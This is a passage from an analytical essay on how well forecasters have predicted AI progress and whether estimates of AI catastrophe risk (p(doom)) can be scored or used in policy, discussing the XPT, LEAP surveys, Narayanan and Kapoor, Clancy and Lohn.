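| Combined judgment (Steinhardt's contest) | MATH record, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Judgment after debate (XPT superforecasters) | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | happened |
| Judgment after debate (XPT experts) | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | happened |
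| Expert panel (LEAP) | FrontierMath record, end of 2025 | 31% | 41% |
| Survey of AI enthusiasts (AI Digest) | FrontierMath record, end of 2025 | 40% | 41% |
| Straight line from past records | FrontierMath record, end of 2025 | 34% to 40% | 41% |
| Straight line (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI matches superforecasters on ForecastBench | November 2026 | probably by July 2026 |
| Mostly unaided estimates (ESPAI) | AI solves a problem like a Millennium Prize Problem | about 2054 | 2026 |
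| Detailed scenario (*AI 2027*) | pace of progress | 100% | about 75% |
| Executive's public statement (Musk) | AI smarter than any human by end of 2025 | yes | no |

Simple extrapolation looks best, but its two FrontierMath figures were calculated after the outcome was known. A forecaster in April 2025 would have had to choose a starting date and a curve shape without that knowledge. The revenue example shows how extrapolation performs when the growth rate changes.

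In most of the other rows, nobody can tell whether the method or the forecaster explains the result. AI Digest's respondents beat LEAP's experts on FrontierMath even though they answered months earlier. They could have been better judges of AI, or just more inclined to expect fast progress in a year when progress was fast. Their survey also gave them a higher starting point, OpenAI's own figure of 24% for its o3 model, while LEAP used Epoch AI's measurement of 19%. Within the AI Digest group, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, which counts somewhat against the idea that optimism about the pace of progress alone explains the result.

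It is also hard to tell how much the method contributed to the worst forecasts. ESPAI's respondents gave unaided estimates, but they were also AI researchers with no particular training in forecasting, and they were looking much further ahead than the people who forecast test scores. Kokotajlo has used scenarios, trends and simulations, so we can't tell from his record which of them helped him.

The XPT's two algorithms provide the closest thing to a test of method alone, because they made every forecast by a fixed rule. Researchers could test the other methods by randomly assigning forecasters to use a trend, a base rate or unaided judgment on the same AI questions, much as the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to training.

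## Whether accuracy on AI progress supports a risk estimate

The XPT allowed a partial test of whether the people who best predicted AI progress were also the best judges of its dangers, because the same people forecast both events that resolved by 2025 and disasters that might happen by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their long-run risk estimates. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

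Neither side can therefore claim that the better forecasters agree with it. But 38 questions are too few to rule out a link between accuracy and risk estimates. Most of the questions weren't about AI, so someone who understood language models unusually well could lose that advantage on other subjects, such as the price of hydrogen. The participants were also so similar in accuracy that luck probably decided much of their ranking. If skill explained only a quarter of the variation in their scores, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and risk estimates would appear as a correlation of about 0.2 between scores and risk estimates, which is barely distinguishable from zero in a sample of 100 people.

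The experts answered the four AI questions more accurately than the superforecasters and were also more worried about AI. This is only one comparison between two groups, so it gives little support to the experts' higher level of concern.

More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The result will favor the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he hasn't.

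### Why small probabilities are hard to test

Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to every event on a long list, another gives 0.1%, and none of the events happens. Each non-event favors the second forecaster, but only by 0.999 to 0.99. If the events are independent, the number of non-events needed to favor 0.1% by 20 to 1 is

log 20 / log(0.999 / 0.99) ≈ 331.

A single event would favor the first forecaster by 10 to 1, enough to cancel out about 254 non-events. Telling a 10% forecast from a 1% forecast is easier and takes about 31 non-events, while telling 0.1% from 0.01% takes about 3,300.

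There are no cases of human extinction against which to score risk estimates. Humanity's survival in past centuries doesn't count as a series of trials, because there was no dangerous AI to survive. Surviving the next decade would also be only weak evidence that the risk was low. Someone who now thinks the ten-year risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1% should favor the 1% figure by only 52 to 48 if humanity survives to 2036.

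Smaller AI accidents are more common, but a good record of forecasting them wouldn't show that someone can forecast extinction. The accidents also may not be independent of each other. If ten companies train similar models in similar ways, a year without an accident at any of them is closer to one observation than to ten.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should disregard these estimates. They think a forecaster needs past cases, a theory or a good track record to convince a skeptic, and that none of these is available for extinction by AI.

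Past cases can't support an estimate of AI risk because it is unclear which of them are similar enough to AI to count, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. Theory can support an estimate for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Nobody has an equivalent model for AI. Calculations based on the brain's computing power rest on much weaker assumptions, and they don't address whether people would lose control of AI.

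A good track record on one kind of question doesn't support a forecast about a different kind. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring can't detect people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F reports these probabilities exactly, while G never reports less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The two would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score.

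Those figures are high partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck on ordinary questions makes the difference between them harder to detect. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. About 100,000 questions would then be enough to tell them apart with the logarithmic score, or about 1,000 if every question concerned such an event. A tournament could do this in principle, but it would need far more than 38 questions.

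Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to study it and a high p(doom) can signal loyalty to a group. They also say that scoring rules encourage people who are considering a wide range of probabilities to report one near the top. This last argument is weak. If I think a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, my overall probability is about 0.5%, and reporting that figure isn't an exaggeration.

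They object to governments relying on such forecasts, but not to researchers or companies making them for their own use. They argue that a state must be able to justify limits on people's freedom, such as a ban on releasing AI models openly, and that it can't do so with a number nobody can explain. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, and Narayanan co-wrote Murphy and colleagues' report on LEAP.

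### Decisions imply probabilities anyway

An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that everyone makes forecasts about AI, whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor do so when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and the employee asked by how much. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers objected that if the risk is so uncertain, they can't be confident of that claim either.

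They would answer that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller. People who could die in an AI disaster might also ask the companies to justify exposing them to that risk.

Disagreements are also easier to examine when people state numbers. The Metaculus employee imagines a skeptic who puts the risk at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. The skeptic sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, while the worrier sees an 80% chance. Such an attack would raise the skeptic's risk estimate to one in a thousand and the worrier's to 10.2%.

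The skeptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, with a one in a thousand risk if it happens, already adds one in 100,000 to the skeptic's total, which is ten times the figure given. This is a good reason to state estimates as numbers, since nobody could have found the mistake if the skeptic had only called the risk "negligible".

The reply's other main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers were still telling readers it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts clearly summarized changing opinion, and within weeks people could check them against what happened. A changing p(doom) can summarize opinion in the same way even if no one knows whether it is getting more accurate.

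Some decisions depend heavily on whose risk estimate is right. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) compares the benefits of faster science with the danger that it would help people engineer deadly viruses. The XPT experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. With the experts' figure, speeding up science is a bad idea if the long-run future is worth more than 100 to 500 years of the world's current welfare. With the superforecasters' figure, that threshold rises to 20,000 to 100,000 years. Clancy does not rely on this calculation alone, and recommends speeding up science while reducing the risks through separate policies.

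### Are the experts just pessimists?

Clancy put the chance that the superforecasters were right at about three in four, partly because some people's pessimism seems to extend to risks unrelated to AI. XPT participants estimated the chance that natural catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The third of participants most worried about AI put it at 0.14%, and the least worried third put it at 0.01%.

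The same gap could mean that the less worried people are too optimistic about everything. Clancy finds this less likely. He argues that pessimists may be drawn to studying catastrophes, but he sees no reason why optimists would do especially well in forecasting tournaments, where overly optimistic forecasts would prove wrong.

Tournaments correct some kinds of optimism much better than others. The Good Judgment Project used the Brier score. If an unlikely event happens, a forecaster who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998, only slightly worse than the 0.980 for one who gave it 1%. A forecaster who habitually expects things to continue as they are could therefore get years of feedback and still be wrong about rare disasters.

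The correlation might reflect different views about how fragile civilization is, rather than a bias. Whether an eruption kills 10% of humanity depends partly on how well societies cope with failed harvests, so someone who thinks civilization is fragile should give higher figures for both volcanoes and AI, and might be right about both. Researchers could investigate this by comparing the 0.14% and the 0.01% with the long geological records of eruptions and impacts.

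Clancy also checked how well experts had forecast another danger, biological attacks. In a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, futurists and biosecurity experts gave probabilities that various groups would carry out such attacks between 2013 and 2022. Clancy added these up and got 1.23 expected attacks from the low ends of the experts' ranges, 2.75 from the midpoints and 5.4 from the high ends, compared with the one attack he counted in that period.

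One attack isn't very surprising on the midpoint figures, although the result looks like a sign of pessimism. If attacks are independent, an expected 2.75 leaves a 24% chance of one or none. Only the high-end figures fit poorly, with a 3% chance of so few. Clancy, and Narayanan and Kapoor, cite evidence that superforecasters are better than experts, but both works predate the XPT's accuracy results, which found the two groups about equally accurate on short-range questions.

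### From fast progress to danger

The Metaculus employee also claims that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI's progress deserve less trust when they dismiss it as hype. This is fair, because calling it hype is partly a claim about what AI can do. But concluding that the people who expected fast progress are also right about the danger requires several more premises.

Accurate forecasts of AI progress support researchers' risk estimates only if the researchers were right because they understood AI, and not just because they tend to expect rapid change and a lot of it happened. Their risk estimates must also depend mainly on how fast AI improves. If the estimates also depend on what AI systems will try to do and how governments will respond, the researchers must be good at judging those things too.

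Carlsmith's chain of premises shows how much a risk estimate can depend on questions other than AI progress. Raising the probability of his first premise, that powerful AI arrives, from 65% to 100% increases his estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. Setting the same premise to 100% for the superforecasters who assessed his premises increases their estimate from 0.21% to 0.26%. The two estimates would still differ by a factor of about thirty, although an early arrival could also make the later premises more likely by leaving people less time to prepare.

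People who underestimated AI progress should still reconsider the part of their risk estimate that depended on that forecast. The XPT superforecasters had already indicated how much they would revise theirs. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose to only 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070.

Nardo doubts that skill with technical trends will carry over to the questions that matter now. In his December 2026 essay, he argues that the best AI forecasters built their reputations when AI's future was mostly a technical matter, and that it now depends more on politics, international relations, the economy and culture. He asks, for example, whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, how the public will react to early disasters, and whether job losses will cause a populist backlash. These questions have no trend line to extend. He also has the impression that the AI Futures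 Project's models take the political response as an input instead of predicting it.

Nardo credits the same forecasters with predicting that AI systems would pursue unintended aims, which would be more relevant to danger than predicting test scores. But the successes he lists are in predicting chatbots, agents, revenue and the size of training runs, so they provide little support for that claim. His argument doesn't support the skeptics either, because a poor record of predicting politics is no reason to think politics will go well.

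### Separating ignorance from chance

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the superforecaster de Neufville (2026) agrees that every decision involves an implicit forecast. But he thinks decision makers often can't do much with the probability of a single outcome, because they also need to know why the outcome might happen and what would make it more or less likely.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests asking experts how much they don't know. He imagines a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two figures represents ignorance.

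An expert on AI risk could likewise split a total of 1 among the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. The table gives some of his examples, including possible answers for the two sides in the adversarial collaboration.

| | For | Against | Ignorance | Probability |
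|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% |
| Expert with almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% |
| Concerned group (hypothetical) | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |
| Skeptics (hypothetical) | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

In the last two rows, the groups see equally strong evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody has asked the groups how they see the evidence, but Lohn thinks, based on their arguments, that they probably disagree about both.

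The distinction between ignorance and evidence against catastrophe matters when combining experts' estimates. Suppose two independent experts give catastrophe 15% and 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they represent evidence against catastrophe, a standard method called Dempster's rule gives 4.2%.

Policymakers would still have to decide what to do about the ignorance. Lohn's formula assumes that the missing evidence would resemble the evidence we have. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes instead would raise the second expert's probability from 25% to almost 50%. Lohn expects that high Plausibility might justify stronger action, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor see the lack of evidence as a reason not to restrict AI development. Lohn admits that experts would still be putting numbers on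 something unknowable, and that the rules for combining their answers can give paradoxical results. His two extra questions, about the strength of the evidence on each side, are useful even without the mathematics.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

Another approach is to give separate estimates for different futures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a LEAP survey from May and June 2026 that asked experts for the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The paper gives the experts' median estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

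| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This format lets readers apply their own view of the pace of AI progress. Someone who gives the rapid scenario a 30% chance and the slow one 70%, ignoring anything in between, would get a risk of 4.4% by 2100. Learning which scenario was true would change the median expert's risk estimate by a factor of five, which is large but much smaller than the 250-fold gap between the two sides in the adversarial collaboration.

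Only the estimate for the scenario that happens can be scored, and it may not be possible to score the 2100 forecasts until 2100. LEAP therefore also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median probability given for this happening by 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The experts and superforecasters think that if it happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035.

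The superforecasters' higher figure counts against the idea that they are simply optimistic about AI, although they may not be the same people who took part in the XPT. But 50 deaths is a tiny fraction of the roughly 800 million in the larger catastrophe. A forecaster who gets the smaller question right will have shown some understanding of AI accidents, but this is very little evidence that they can judge whether one could spread across the world.

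Other LEAP questions will resolve sooner. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. For 2028, the experts' median forecast was $35 billion if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. They also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the models had already been released. Questions like these could at least start to build the political track record that Nardo finds missing.

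MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers an even shorter period, five years. A panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes in that time. The risks aren't independent, but if they were, the chance of at least one such outcome would be at least 85%. The list includes discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, so "catastrophic" must cover much more than mass death. Five years is short enough to learn whether the panel was too pessimistic, provided that people can agree on which outcomes count as catastrophic.

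### What AI forecasters have and haven't shown

AI systems are now about level with top human forecasters on standard questions, and in August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in an ongoing Metaculus tournament, according to de Neufville. They still may not make up for the shortage of qualified human forecasters, because a forecast of AI risk is usually conditional, long-range or both.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasting questions than at ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had probably improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

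Policymakers usually want to know what effects a policy would have, which is harder still to predict. If AI disasters are more common in countries with strict AI laws, the laws might have failed, or governments might have passed them because they expected disasters. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Nobody knows yet whether skill at predicting these effects in the game carries over to real politics.

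AI forecasters are too new to have decades of scored forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes ForecastBench for leaving out the emerging risks and problems with little data that decision makers ask about, and for comparing AI with superforecasters' answers from 2024. It also notes that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with prediction-market prices when the model could see those prices. An AI that relies so heavily on other people's estimates wouldn't provide an independent check on p(doom).

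*AI forecasting in 2026* warns that when an AI is tested on questions with known answers, information about the outcome often leaks to it. Such leaks could undermine one quick test of long-range forecasting, which is to ask an AI about past decades.

Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it solved one in September.
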